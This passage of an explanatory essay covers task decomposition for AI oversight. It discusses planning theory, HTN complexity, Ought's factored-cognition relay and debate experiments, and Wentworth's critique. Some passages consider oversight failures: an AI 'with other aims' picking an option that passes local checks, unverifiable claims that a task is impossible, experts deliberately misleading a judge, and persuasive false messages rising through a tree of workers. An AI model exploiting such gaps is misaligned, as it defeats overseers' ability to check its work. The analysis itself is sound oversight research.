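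Flexible plans take more work to handle because the planner has to keep track of everything it has left open. The slide therefore recommends the planner whose plans make the firmest commitments while still leaving most problems trivially serializable. Veloso and Blythe (1994), in *Linkability*, explain that partial-order planners commit to causal links much as other planners commit to an order of steps, and that a bad link can also force a planner to backtrack. They describe a series of domains in which a planner that puts every step in order consistently beats a partial-order one.

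An overseer faces a similar choice. If the overseer freezes each worker's output after approving it, later workers can only add steps to the end, and many subtasks will conflict. Letting later workers insert steps into approved work avoids some of these conflicts, but the overseer then has to recheck whatever the new steps affect.

### How hard single subgoals are

Nobody seems to have counted how many real problems fall into each class. The best evidence comes from the problems researchers use to compare planners. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) introduced a measure called width, which is roughly the number of facts a planner has to track together to follow a shortest plan.

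More exactly, a goal that is not already true has width at most k if a chain of groups of facts leads to it, with at most k facts in each group. The first group must already be true, and adding one suitable action to any shortest plan for a group must give a shortest plan for the next. Every shortest plan for the last group must also be a shortest plan for the goal. For example, to clear a block with several others on top, a robot can put the top block on the table, then the next one, and so on. Each group in this chain is a single fact, so the width is 1.

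The search explores outwards from the starting state. At width 1, it discards any state that doesn't make some fact true for the first time. At width 2, it keeps a state only if that state is the first to make some pair of facts true together. With 100 facts, the search keeps at most about 100 states at width 1 and 10,000 at width 2, although there may be up to 2¹⁰⁰ states.

Lipovetzky and Geffner split benchmark problems from 37 domains into 37,921 problems with one goal each. Averaged over the domains, the search solved 37% at width 1 and another 51% at width 2. The other 12% or so needed a greater width or remained unsolved. The search solved more than 90% of all the problems, while ordinary breadth-first search solved less than a quarter. So in these domains most single subgoals are easy, and the difficulty comes from achieving several together.

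They then gave the original problems, with all their goals, to a planner that looks for any state with one more goal achieved, commits to it and continues from there. It solved 819 of 1,150 (71%). While the planner searches for the next goal, it can disturb goals it has already achieved, as long as they are all true again when it stops, so its success on a problem doesn't show that the problem is serializable in Korf's sense. In effect it finds macros as it goes, which helps explain how it solved all 50 Eight Puzzle problems.

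The planner did badly when a mistake could not be undone. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a box pushed into the wrong corner can never be moved out. The planner solved 3 of 30 Sokoban problems, while a planner that used estimates of the distance to the goal solved 23. Checking that each stage has achieved another goal is not enough if the stage may also have made the remaining goals impossible.

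*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) gives this a firmer theoretical basis. Getting one particular block onto another has width 2, but blocks-world problems in general have no upper limit on their width. Many such domains do have a limit on what the paper calls serialized width, meaning that some rule splits every problem into stages of small width that a planner can complete one after another without backtracking. The planner will find a plan in polynomial time, though perhaps not the shortest. People can write these rules by hand, and programs can learn them from small examples.

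### When the order is known and the work is still hard

A serializable problem can still take a very long time to solve. In *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, Brafman and Domshlak (2011) study problems in which each action changes only one variable. They draw a causal graph, with an arrow from p to q if some action that changes q requires p to have a particular value. In their spacecraft example, a valve turns on only when its driver is open and a safety unit indicates that the operation is safe, so the graph has arrows from the driver and the safety unit to the valve.

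If the arrows never form a loop and every action is reversible, the subgoals are serializable. The solver can set the valve first and the driver afterwards, because it can then change the driver without touching the valve. A planner for NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft used this to handle its subgoals one at a time. Its designers argued that engineered systems often have causal graphs without loops, so engineers can sometimes make a system easier to plan for by choosing how to connect its parts.

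The cost depends on the shape of the graph.

| Causal graph | Cost of planning |
|---|---|
| The graph has no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows, and only a limited number of arrows enter each variable | Polynomial time |
| There is at most one directed path between any two variables | Deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete |
| There are no directed loops | The shortest plan can be exponentially long |

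These results helped settle an old question about how hard it is to plan with serializable subgoals. Brafman and Domshlak's answer, which they call "somewhat disappointing", is that finding a good order may be hard, and planning may still be hard once the order is known. The 1986 thesis had already shown that, in the worst case, finding the order takes as much computation as solving the whole problem by brute force.

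A row of 20 switches shows how the second difficulty arises. The first switch can be flipped at any time. Any other switch can be flipped only when the one just before it is on and all those before that are off. All the switches are off at first, and the goal is to have only the last one on. The causal graph has no loops, and every flip is reversible. The right order is also clear: turn on the last switch, then turn off the earlier ones, which can no longer affect it. Anyone can check each subgoal by looking at one switch. But turning on the last switch takes 524,288 flips, and the whole task takes 1,048,575.

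## Planning a trip with a hierarchy of tasks

The planners described so far look for actions that make a set of conditions true. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner instead starts with a task, such as visiting a client, and breaks it down into smaller tasks until only actions remain. This is closer to how people delegate work and to how oversight schemes divide it. In *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) defined HTN planning precisely, almost twenty years after the first such programs, and worked out how hard it is.

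### Breaking down the trip

Ana has to meet a client in Lisbon, and her employer will pay up to $1,000 for a flight, a hotel and a room to meet in.

An HTN has two main kinds of task. A primitive task is an action with preconditions and effects. A planner must break down a compound task using a method, which is a list of smaller tasks and the constraints on them. A compound task can have several methods. For example, Ana could go by train, but here she flies.

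| Task | Method | Smaller tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the client | Go in person | Travel there and back; stay in Lisbon; hold the meeting |
| Travel there and back | By air | Buy a ticket; fly out; fly home |
| Stay in Lisbon | At a hotel | Book the hotel; check in; check out |
| Hold the meeting | In a hired room | Hire the room; meet the client |

The planner begins with "visit the client" and replaces it with the three tasks in the first row. It then replaces each of those, carrying the constraints down to the new tasks. After four replacements it has eight actions. It must still choose a flight, hotel and meeting room, and put the actions in an order that satisfies every constraint.

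Erol and colleagues allow three types of constraint. An ordering constraint requires one task to come before another. A binding constraint requires two tasks to refer to the same thing, so that the flight and the hotel are for the same city. A state constraint requires a fact to hold just before a task, just after it, or from one task to another. For example, Ana must be in Lisbon just before the meeting, and her room reservation must stand from the time she makes it until the meeting starts. A state constraint that spans two tasks, like the one on the reservation, does the same job as a causal link. Practical planners often handle limited resources, such as money, with extra functions called critics.

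In the finished plan, Ana makes the three bookings, flies out, checks in, meets the client, checks out and flies home. The meeting falls in the middle of the travel task, so the planner has to interleave the steps of the two tasks.

An HTN can express requirements that a list of goal conditions can't. A round trip ends where it began, so no condition on Ana's final location describes it. Methods can also restrict how the planner reaches a goal. In an example from Erol and colleagues, someone without a driver's licence needs to get to New York. A planner given only the destination might have them learn to drive, but a method can allow driving only for people who already have a licence. An overseer could likewise use methods to approve how an AI does a task as well as the result.

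A planner could plan each branch of the trip separately and join the results if the branches didn't affect each other. Tsuneto, Nau and Hendler explain in *Plan-Refinement Strategies and Search-Space Size* that planners usually can't do this because goals interact, so they keep track of the whole plan while working on any part of it. The order in which a planner settles the details can change the size of the search exponentially. One simple rule is to settle whatever has the fewest options first, such as a meeting that the client can attend on only one day. The researchers tested this rule on 50 random search problems. The order made a difference in 47 of them, and in 32 of those the rule gave the smallest search they could find.

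### Three good bookings and a bad trip

Suppose Ana's employer gives each branch to a different worker. The first buys a ticket to fly out on Wednesday and home on Friday. The second books a central hotel from Monday to Wednesday. The third reserves a meeting room for Tuesday, when the client is free. Each booking satisfies the instructions for its branch, but Ana will land the day after her meeting. A checker could catch this by comparing the ticket with the meeting room reservation.

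Comparing bookings in pairs is not always enough. Suppose the workers now agree on the dates and have these options:

| Booking | Cheap | Medium | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $300 | $400 | $500 |
| Hotel | $200 | $300 | $400 |
| Meeting room | $200 | $300 | $400 |

They choose a $400 flight, a $300 hotel and a $400 meeting room, which cost $1,100 together, though no two cost more than $800. A more careful checker might ask whether each pair leaves enough money for the cheapest version of the third booking, and it always does. The flight and hotel leave $300 for a meeting room, the flight and meeting room leave $200 for a hotel, and the hotel and meeting room leave $300 for a flight. Every pair therefore passes this check too, even though the three bookings together are over budget.

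Each booking uses up part of a shared budget without undoing any other booking. No single purchase causes the overspending, so comparing one step with one causal link would miss it. The global check is very easy here because everyone knows that costs add up. It is much harder when nobody knows how the parts combine, as with the software updates that were unsafe only in groups of three.

### A budget for each branch

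The employer could instead set limits in advance: $400 for the flight, $300 for the hotel and $300 for the meeting room. If every booking is within its limit, the total can't exceed $1,000, so the workers no longer need to know what the others are spending. A checker can approve each booking separately.

However, the limits rule out many good trips. The table allows 27 combinations, of which 17 cost at most $1,000. Only eight of those 17 are within the limits, and no other way of dividing the $1,000 would allow more. For example, the limits exclude a $500 flight with the cheapest hotel and meeting room, although that trip costs $900. If the cheaper flights sell out, the first worker will report that the task is impossible, even though three affordable trips remain.

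The workers could instead book in turn from a shared account, each leaving enough for the cheapest versions of the remaining bookings. The first worker can then buy any of the flights. If that worker spends $500, the second can spend up to $300 on the hotel, which leaves at least $200 for the meeting room. All 17 affordable trips remain possible, and every worker can afford a booking. Each check is still nearly local, since it needs only the booking, the account balance and the lowest prices for the remaining bookings. But the workers can no longer work at the same time, and somebody has to find out those lowest prices in advance, so the method can fail if prices rise.

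Fixing the dates has a similar effect. If everyone knows that Ana will arrive on Monday and leave on Wednesday, a checker can examine each booking alone, but the trip can no longer move to Thursday if flights are cheaper then.

### Interleaving and undecidability

Ana's trip has a limited number of versions, so a computer could try them all. Some HTN problems have no such limit, because a method can be recursive, meaning that it leads back to the task it breaks down. For example, a method might break "visit the remaining clients" into "visit one client, then visit the remaining clients".

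Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence is undecidable for HTNs in general, which means no program can always answer correctly whether a given problem has a plan. A program can eventually find a plan if there is one, but if there isn't, it may search forever. Plan existence is undecidable even if the problem has no variables and every method consists of at most two tasks in a fixed order.

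The proof uses grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of letters. HTN methods can imitate the rules of a context-free grammar by breaking a task into smaller tasks until only actions that stand for letters remain. The proof takes two such grammars and gives each its own task. The preconditions of the actions force the two tasks to take turns, so when one produces a letter, the other must match it before the first can produce another. A plan therefore exists exactly when the two grammars have a string in common, and computer scientists already knew that no program can decide this for every pair of context-free grammars.

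Either task would be easy on its own, since a program can always determine whether a single context-free grammar produces any strings. The difficulty comes from interleaving two tasks that can each go on indefinitely, when a choice made early in one may not fit the other until much later.

This can happen even in a world with finitely many states, because an HTN task may require going back to the same state, as when someone has to run three laps of a track. The planner therefore can't discard every plan that visits a state twice, as it could if it only had to reach a goal state, so it can't rule out longer and longer plans.

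Restricting either the recursion or the order of the tasks makes the problem decidable. For problems without variables, the results are as follows.

| Restriction | How hard it is to decide whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| No recursion: a task can only become tasks at lower levels | Decidable, even with interleaving |
| Every list of tasks, including the initial one, is in a fixed order | Decidable in exponential time, and at least PSPACE-hard |
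| Regular: each list has at most one compound task, and every other task comes definitely before or after it | PSPACE-complete |
| Actions only, in any order | NP-complete |
| Actions only, in a fixed order | Polynomial time |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. Ordinary planning without variables is also PSPACE-complete. Variables generally make planning harder. For instance, a regular problem with variables may need an exponential amount of memory.

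A fixed order helps because each task has to finish before the next one starts. The planner can then describe a task by its starting state, its final state and the facts that must stay true in between. It can store whether each combination is possible without storing how the task was done. Ana's trip doesn't fit this order, because the meeting happens in the middle of both the travel task and the hotel stay. The employer could fix this by regrouping the eight actions into tasks that follow one another: make the three bookings, fly out and check in, meet the client, then check out and fly home. But then three tasks would each contain part of the travel, and no single worker would be responsible for all of it.

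Small changes can make a decidable problem undecidable. In *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, Tang and Bercher (2026) study methods that contain at most one compound task, with actions before and after it but never alongside it. If the initial list also has this form, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the list consists of two compound tasks in no particular order, the problem is undecidable, even with the same restriction on methods. Tang and Bercher identify interleaving as the main cause. They also clear up a confusion about the word "regular". Erol and colleagues' definition allowed actions on both sides of the compound task, but recent papers require that task to come last, probably because of a mistaken note in a table by Erol and colleagues.

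These results are about deciding whether a plan exists, so they don't prevent an overseer from checking a finished one. Once a plan is complete, with every action in order and every booking chosen, a computer can quickly check it against the constraints. Oversight is harder when an AI reports that a task can't be done within the rules, because there may be no general way to check this.

### Outlines that can't be filled in

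An HTN planner saves work by choosing an outline before working out the details. Ana's employer might first decide that she will meet the client on Tuesday, then look at prices. If a trade fair has pushed every hotel up to $600 that night, the employer will have to change the outline and try Thursday.

A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if this never happens. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defines the property to mean that whenever a problem has a detailed solution, a planner can fill in every abstract solution without going back to a more abstract level. The paper also gives conditions that guarantee the property, and a program can check these conditions in polynomial time.

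Most hierarchies don't have this property, so Bacchus and Yang also worked out what happens without it in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. Their hierarchy has n levels, and a planner can fill in each outline in up to B ways at the next level down. The probability that the planner can fill in any given outline is p, which is 1 under downward refinement. Each gap in an outline takes k actions to fill, and the planner has b options for each action, so filling one gap takes about bᵏ steps of search. A complete plan has length L = kⁿ, so searching for the whole plan without a hierarchy would take about bᴸ steps.

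If the planner uses more levels for longer problems, so that k stays the same, the expected work depends on p as follows.

| Probability that an outline can be filled in | Expected work when a solution exists |
|---|---|
| p = 1 | Proportional to L |
| Between 1/B and 1 | Proportional to L, multiplied by roughly pB for each level |
| p = 1/B | Proportional to L log L |
| Below 1/B | Proportional to L |

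If B is 10 and half of all outlines can be filled in (p = 0.5), each extra level multiplies the work by about five. This is worse than if almost no outlines worked, because the planner would then discover most bad outlines quickly. With intermediate probabilities, it may fill in several levels before reaching a dead end. Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, conclude that abstraction greatly speeds up the search when p is very high or very low, but may not help in between. In practice B is usually large, so p is rarely low enough to help, since it would have to be below 1/B. In their experiments, hierarchies helped only when most outlines could be filled in, and sometimes slowed the planner down when most could not.

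The table also assumes that the planner can fill each gap separately. Suppose each gap needs four actions, with three options for each action. Filling five independent gaps takes about 5 × 3⁴ = 405 steps. If the gaps interact so much that the planner has to fill them all together, it takes about 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, steps.

Bacchus and Yang found that, for a given set of probabilities, it is usually better if the chance of success rises towards the lower levels. The employer should therefore check for whatever is most likely to ruin the trip, such as the trade fair, before anyone compares details such as hotel breakfasts.

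An outline that can be filled in may still be a poor choice. In their slides *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell point out that a room-tidying robot's decisions at different levels, such as which object to put away next and how to grasp it, depend on each other. If the robot makes these decisions strictly from the top down, its plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

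### Approving an outline before the details exist

In 2007 Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed a way to tell whether an outline will work without filling in its details. For each abstract task, the planner has a description of every state that can be reached by at least one way of doing the task. They called this an angelic semantics because the planner chooses how to do the task and will pick a way that suits its goal.

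With the dates already fixed, Ana's employer has $1,000 for the three bookings. After the flight is booked, the employer can have $700, $600 or $500 left. After the hotel, it can have any multiple of $100 from $100 to $500, and after the meeting room, $0, $100, $200 or $300. Since at least one outcome is possible, the employer can approve the outline before choosing any of the bookings. If hotels cost $600, the first two bookings would leave at most $100, which isn't enough for a meeting room, so the employer could reject the outline just as early.

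Exact descriptions are often too complicated to compute, so the planner can use two approximations. One includes only states the task can definitely reach, and the other includes every state it might be able to reach. The planner can approve an outline if the goal is among the states the outline can definitely reach, and reject it if the goal isn't among the states it might reach. Otherwise the planner has to work out more of the details. Any outline approved this way can be filled in, so downward refinement holds for all approved outlines.

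Once the employer has approved the outline, they can work backwards to set a budget for each branch. To finish with $100, for example, they could require $400 to be left before the meeting room is hired and $700 before the hotel is booked. Each of the three workers then has $300 to spend and can book separately. These limits serve the same purpose as the ones set in advance, but the employer now knows that every worker can meet them.

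These descriptions can also include costs. Wolfe's thesis, *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, uses bounds on the cost of each outline to find plans that are provably good, or even the best that the hierarchy allows, sometimes exponentially faster than earlier algorithms. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) requires a closer match between the abstract and detailed models. If what an agent can do in one corresponds exactly to what it can do in the other, the agent can plan with the abstract model and then fill in each abstract action independently.

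Goldman (2009), in *A Semantics for HTN Methods*, criticized the angelic approach for considering only the finished plan. When someone carries out the plan, circumstances determine some of the choices, and the results may not be helpful. For instance, someone else may take the last $200 hotel room. Goldman adds that goals can also interfere with each other during planning.

An angelic guarantee means that at least one way of doing the task is good, which is useful to an overseer if the worker is looking for it. A careless AI, or one with other aims, might choose a different way. The overseer of such an AI needs a guarantee that covers every result that could pass the local check. The advance limits provide this, since the total stays within $1,000 whichever permitted bookings the workers choose.

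### Contracts between workers

Software engineers use a similar guarantee, called an interface contract, to verify large programs in parts. The contract specifies what must be true before a component runs, what will be true afterwards, and often what the component may change. Engineers check each component against its own contract without having to look inside the others, and then check that the contracts fit together.

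A contract for the hotel worker might be: "Given Ana's arrival and departure dates, book every night between them, spend at most $300, and don't change any other booking." This would prevent both failures above, provided the other workers have matching contracts. But whoever writes the contracts has to think of everything the workers share. If Ana's employer also allows only one booking per day on the company card, the three workers could all keep their contracts and still fail.

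Goldman wanted something like this for HTN methods. The planner SHOP2 guarantees that a method will never produce an illegal plan, but not that the method is good for its task. Goldman therefore gave SHOP2's methods and plans a precise meaning in ConGolog, an existing formal language for concurrent programs. People could then check whether a property holds in any plan containing a given method, much as they verify programs.

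However, the planner can insert steps from other tasks in the middle of a method, so a method isn't quite like a procedure in a program. In one of Goldman's examples, a satellite points its antenna at a ground station, sends some data and then ends the transmission. Each step is correct, but another task might turn the antenna halfway through, so the method has to protect the antenna's direction until the transmission is over. When tasks interleave, a contract has to cover what must stay true during each task, as well as its beginning and end.

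Clear boundaries between tasks also make plans easier to repair. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) describes an algorithm that tries to replace only the failed task while keeping the rest of the plan workable. If it can't, it moves up to the larger task that contains the failed one and tries again. If an airline cancels Ana's flight, a planner would first look for another that still gets her to the meeting. It would reconsider the hotel and the meeting only if no such flight existed. The algorithm tests whether Ana can still carry out the remaining steps, so it would accept a replacement flight that cost too much unless the planner also tracked spending.

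### Subgoals and non-interference

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that subgoals come with an implicit constraint not to interfere with one another. In their example, someone baking a chocolate cake has to go out for cocoa powder. Because they want the cocoa for the cake, they also have a reason to protect the eggs and the oven. If cocoa were their only goal, it wouldn't matter if they broke the eggs on the way out. Similarly, each cook in a restaurant has a reason to leave things where the others can find them. Wentworth and Lorell hope that an AI whose goals were all like this would be easier to correct and to work with.

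A good travel assistant does behave this way. An assistant who books a hotel so that Ana can attend a meeting will ask when the meeting is and won't spend the whole $1,000 on a suite, but one who only wants to book the best possible hotel has no reason to ask or to limit the spending.

But good intentions wouldn't have prevented either failure. The dates clashed because the workers didn't know what the others had booked. Wentworth and Lorell recognize that cooks need to share information, but wanting to avoid a clash doesn't tell workers what the others have booked. Each worker might also sincerely try to leave enough of the budget for the others. The $400 flight leaves $600, which is enough for a $300 hotel and a $300 meeting room. The workers need a limit or a running total to know that they are spending too much.

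Sometimes one branch should make things harder for another. If Ana badly needs to sleep on the way, the $500 direct flight may be worth a worse hotel. To decide this, someone has to compare the branches by their effect on the whole trip, and the rule "don't interfere" gives no way to do that. Similarly, a Rubik's Cube solver that never disturbed finished pieces would get stuck.

The argument is also hard to combine with the self-contained subtasks of factored cognition, because a worker must know what a subtask is for to infer what to protect. A worker told only to "find a hotel in Lisbon for under $400" can't tell that the other bookings need some of the money. Whoever divides the task has to state this implicit demand in the instructions.

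### Methods written by language models

People usually write HTN methods by hand, and writing enough of them is hard. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) calls the need for a complete and correct set of methods a major obstacle to using HTN planners. Language models can suggest a way to break down almost any task, but they can't guarantee that the resulting plan will work.

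*ChatHTN* (2025) combines HTN planning with ChatGPT. The planner uses its own methods where it can. When it has no method for a task, it asks ChatGPT to break the task down, then returns to ordinary HTN planning. It is designed to stay sound even though ChatGPT's suggestions may be wrong. A later paper adds a way for the planner to learn reusable methods from ChatGPT's answers and tests it on two standard planning domains. The learning procedure also preserves soundness.

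Soundness guarantees only that a plan satisfies the formal description of the problem. If that description includes Ana's dates, a sound planner won't return a plan in which she misses the meeting, whatever ChatGPT suggests. But a plan that costs $1,100 is still sound if nobody included the budget. A sound plan may also be wasteful, like the two separate trips for bread and milk. And the planner may fail to find a plan because ChatGPT never suggested the right method.

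The guarantee is weaker if a language model also writes the descriptions of the actions, as it might in the kind of modelling discussed in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025). A planner that has the wrong preconditions for boarding a flight can accept a plan that doesn't work. It is safer to let language models write heuristics, which estimate which options a planner should try first, as in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026). A bad heuristic can waste time or lead to a worse plan, but it can't make an invalid plan pass as long as the planner still checks every step against descriptions that people trust.

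## Programmers in relay: ten minutes each on a shared problem

An HTN planner keeps the whole plan in memory while it works on any part of it, but workers under factored cognition have to do their parts without having the whole plan in mind. In the autumn of 2018, Ought tested whether programmers could work this way. Each volunteer spent ten minutes on a problem and then handed it to someone who had never seen it.

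### How the relay worked

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both some mathematics and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and Owain Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem.

The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes the next player took over the document and the code. Players could read everything their predecessors had left and use the time as they liked. Ten minutes may be barely enough to understand a hard problem, so most players could help only if an earlier player had set out a small job that made sense by itself. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website confirms automatically.

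Checking the whole solution therefore took no extra effort. The experiment tested whether people could divide the work and do it in pieces, and had little to do with whether checks on the pieces can be trusted.

In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans describe several of the relays.

| Problem | Length of the relay | Result |
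|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 attempts | Solved, with each player building quickly on the last |
| Empty Chairs | 7 people | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | Wrong by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | Unsolved, probably because of one wrong line of code |

The low score of four out of 40 may partly reflect a lack of time. The 48 hours of work averaged only 72 minutes per problem, and the researchers had expected a relay to be much slower than one person. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The other 15 got 50 minutes at most, so they may simply have run out of players.

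Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these problems than the usual way of working. They said "probably" because they had not made a rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve with practice. Goldhaber later added that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault. Ought noted in a progress report from the time that some players couldn't have solved the problems alone. Others needed several turns to learn that leaving the next player in a good position was better than pushing for as much progress as possible.

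### A bug that survived 41 players

In the longest relay, programmers tried to count the pandigital step numbers below 10⁴⁰. A step number is one whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The program kept a record of which digits had appeared, but one line marked each number's first digit as absent. With this bug, the program would treat the 9 in 9876543210 as missing and leave out the smallest number that should count.

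The players made substantial progress on the rest of the problem, but the bug was still there when the last of them finished. Goldhaber and Evans thought the problem was too big and complicated for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

One wrong line spoiled the whole program, but this isn't the kind of interaction that planners study, because the line was wrong whatever the other players did. A local check could have caught it. Exactly one ten-digit number qualifies, and the program would have found none, so a player could have discovered the mistake without reading most of the code. Ought listed tests for subproblems among the strategies that seemed to help. The 41 players needed more local checks, unlike the inspector who passed the dirty floor, whose local check could never have worked.

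### The cost of catching up

One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. Sometimes it took the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. The participant compared this to returning to one's own abandoned project without good notes. A person in that position also loses time, even though there are no other workers to conflict with.

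Suppose a problem needs 40 minutes of productive work, and each player spends eight minutes catching up. A ten-minute turn then leaves two productive minutes, so the relay needs 20 players and 200 minutes. With half-hour turns, two players are enough. If catching up takes ten minutes, the ten-minute relay never finishes, even when none of its subtasks interact.

Better notes reduce this overhead. Players began to label their contributions and cross out dead ends, and on a problem about triples of primes they spent some later turns tidying the document. The same participant made the most progress when someone had written down a definite next step. One such step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and did not require understanding the full problem. Goldhaber came to think that people should first decide what each piece of work will return to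 whoever asked for it, much like writing an interface contract.

Better notes don't stop subtasks from interacting. An engineer who joined a later debate about the experiment described a job where sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem was to notice that the customer needed something else. A laser specialist with perfect notes about the laser would still miss the fix in the algorithm.

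The relay offers little clear evidence of this. The tiny error in A Scoop of Blancmange might have come from an interaction, if a value was accurate enough for one step but not for the final answer, or it might equally have been an ordinary mistake. Most of the recorded trouble, including the long documents and the bug, is consistent with the difficulty of catching up on earlier work.

### Mosaic and its trees

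Ought ran another series of experiments with an app called Mosaic, which arranges the work as a tree. One user divides a question into subquestions, and other users answer those or divide them further. Each user sees only one question in the tree.

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people. Most of the questions were reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and users generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought found that the time limit caused frantic activity, and came to prefer limiting how many characters a user could read and write. Users also disagreed about whether to use all the time allotted to their branch or return what they didn't need. Ought tentatively concluded that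 factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In March 2019, Ought stopped dividing tasks and began dividing the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that dividing any interesting task required extremely large trees of subtasks, and that an answer is often easier to check than to produce. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. Whenever the judge asked a question, another judge had to choose between two answers to it.

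These trees also grew too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and did not reach an answer. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the others. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) ran a smaller experiment using arguments that experts had written in advance about film reviews. Each argument had a main claim, subclaims that supported it, and short quotations that supported the subclaims. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed, so it relied almost entirely on the assumption that an argument is good if each of its parts is good.

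At its best, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the settings for combining judgments after seeing the data. With another reasonable choice, only 60% of the claims the method accepted were true. Judges given the same step often disagreed widely.

These experiments contain the clear interactions that the relay lacks. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations call the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which makes the claim look likely. Elsewhere the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities, where S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text:

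P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The judge can read the quotation correctly but still misjudge the claim, because other evidence changes what the quotation means. In the three-block problem, a critic could expose a conflict by pointing to one move and one causal link. Here the critic had only about 200 characters for a rebuttal, which was too little to show the interaction when the evidence against the claim was scattered through a 5,000-character review.

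True claims had a similar problem. In one review, a long paragraph describes the indignities a woman endures until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no sentence in it reveals much about the film's quality, so no short quotation could support the claim.

Still, interactions were not the main reason the method accepted false claims. Ought examined nine such cases under one choice of settings. Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three, but in eight, judges overlooked that key evidence was missing, and in eight, a single step was too complicated. For example, the subclaims in one case showed that a reviewer was excited to see a banned film spread abroad, but not that the reviewer was glad about its political message in particular. The judge of that step had both the subclaims and the main claim, and could have noticed the gap.

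Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, an AI assistant for forecasting and later for research. In *AMA*, a 2022 question-and-answer session, the team recalled that a failed experiment was hard to interpret because they couldn't tell whether a simpler task would have been a better test or whether the method itself didn't work.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth thought the answer was obvious. He argued in a 2022 post that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people knew that humans factor problems badly. He described the post as an uncharitable rant, not his considered opinion. In it, he called the endless tree of delegation behind factored cognition "The Infinite Bureaucracy".

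Wentworth cited the relay as confirmation. A participant told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth wrote that this basically matched the official account. The participant's description fits the messy documents and the low success rate, but not Prize Strings, where players built on each other's work. Wentworth also said each turn lasted about five minutes, though he wasn't sure.

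Wentworth's other examples came from business. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law, but he expected an owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the two together. One commenter attributed this to the difficulty of communicating between two brains. If so, the problem resembles the time relay programmers spend catching up. But the clauses of a contract also affect each other's value, so the owner may not know what to ask for until the lawyer explains what each request would rule out.

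In the comments, Wentworth agreed that many problems can be factored, and cited production lines and competitive markets. But he argued that an alignment strategy based on factoring has to divide every subproblem, then every part of those subproblems, and "it only takes one non-human-factorable subproblem to mess it all up".

A commenter objected that groups clearly achieve things individuals can't, and that successful start-ups tend to have many employees. Wentworth replied that this was beside the point, since a group of 100 can do whatever one person can by letting one member do it. The question is whether the group can succeed when nobody does a large share of the work.

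### Conflicting interests and cheap coordination

Wei Dai replied that companies, unlike the proposed trees, have employees with interests of their own and can't afford as many coordinators as they might need. Economists explain the inefficiency of organisations largely by conflicting interests. A tree of copies of one well-meaning worker would have no such conflicts and almost unlimited labour. Wei Dai was also sceptical of these trees, but thought Wentworth had not shown why they would fail as companies do.

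Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. He also described how a tree of honest workers could go wrong. Someone far down might ignore the question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive enough, each person passes it on, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, the most persuasive messages may be the ones that reach the top.

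Another commenter gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other to be honest, but they struggled to find out how much an action would harm the others, so they spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They saved most of that negotiation by putting a price on each small risk of infection and letting people decide for themselves.

The relay gives Wentworth some support, because its players struggled even though they were volunteers who all wanted the same answer. But they were strangers with uneven skills and little practice, so the result is weak evidence of how well identical, practised workers would do.

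Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that a developer could work out a good coordination protocol once and give it to every copy of an AI, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed, but thought that anyone relying on such a protocol should make it central to the proposal and test it on people first.

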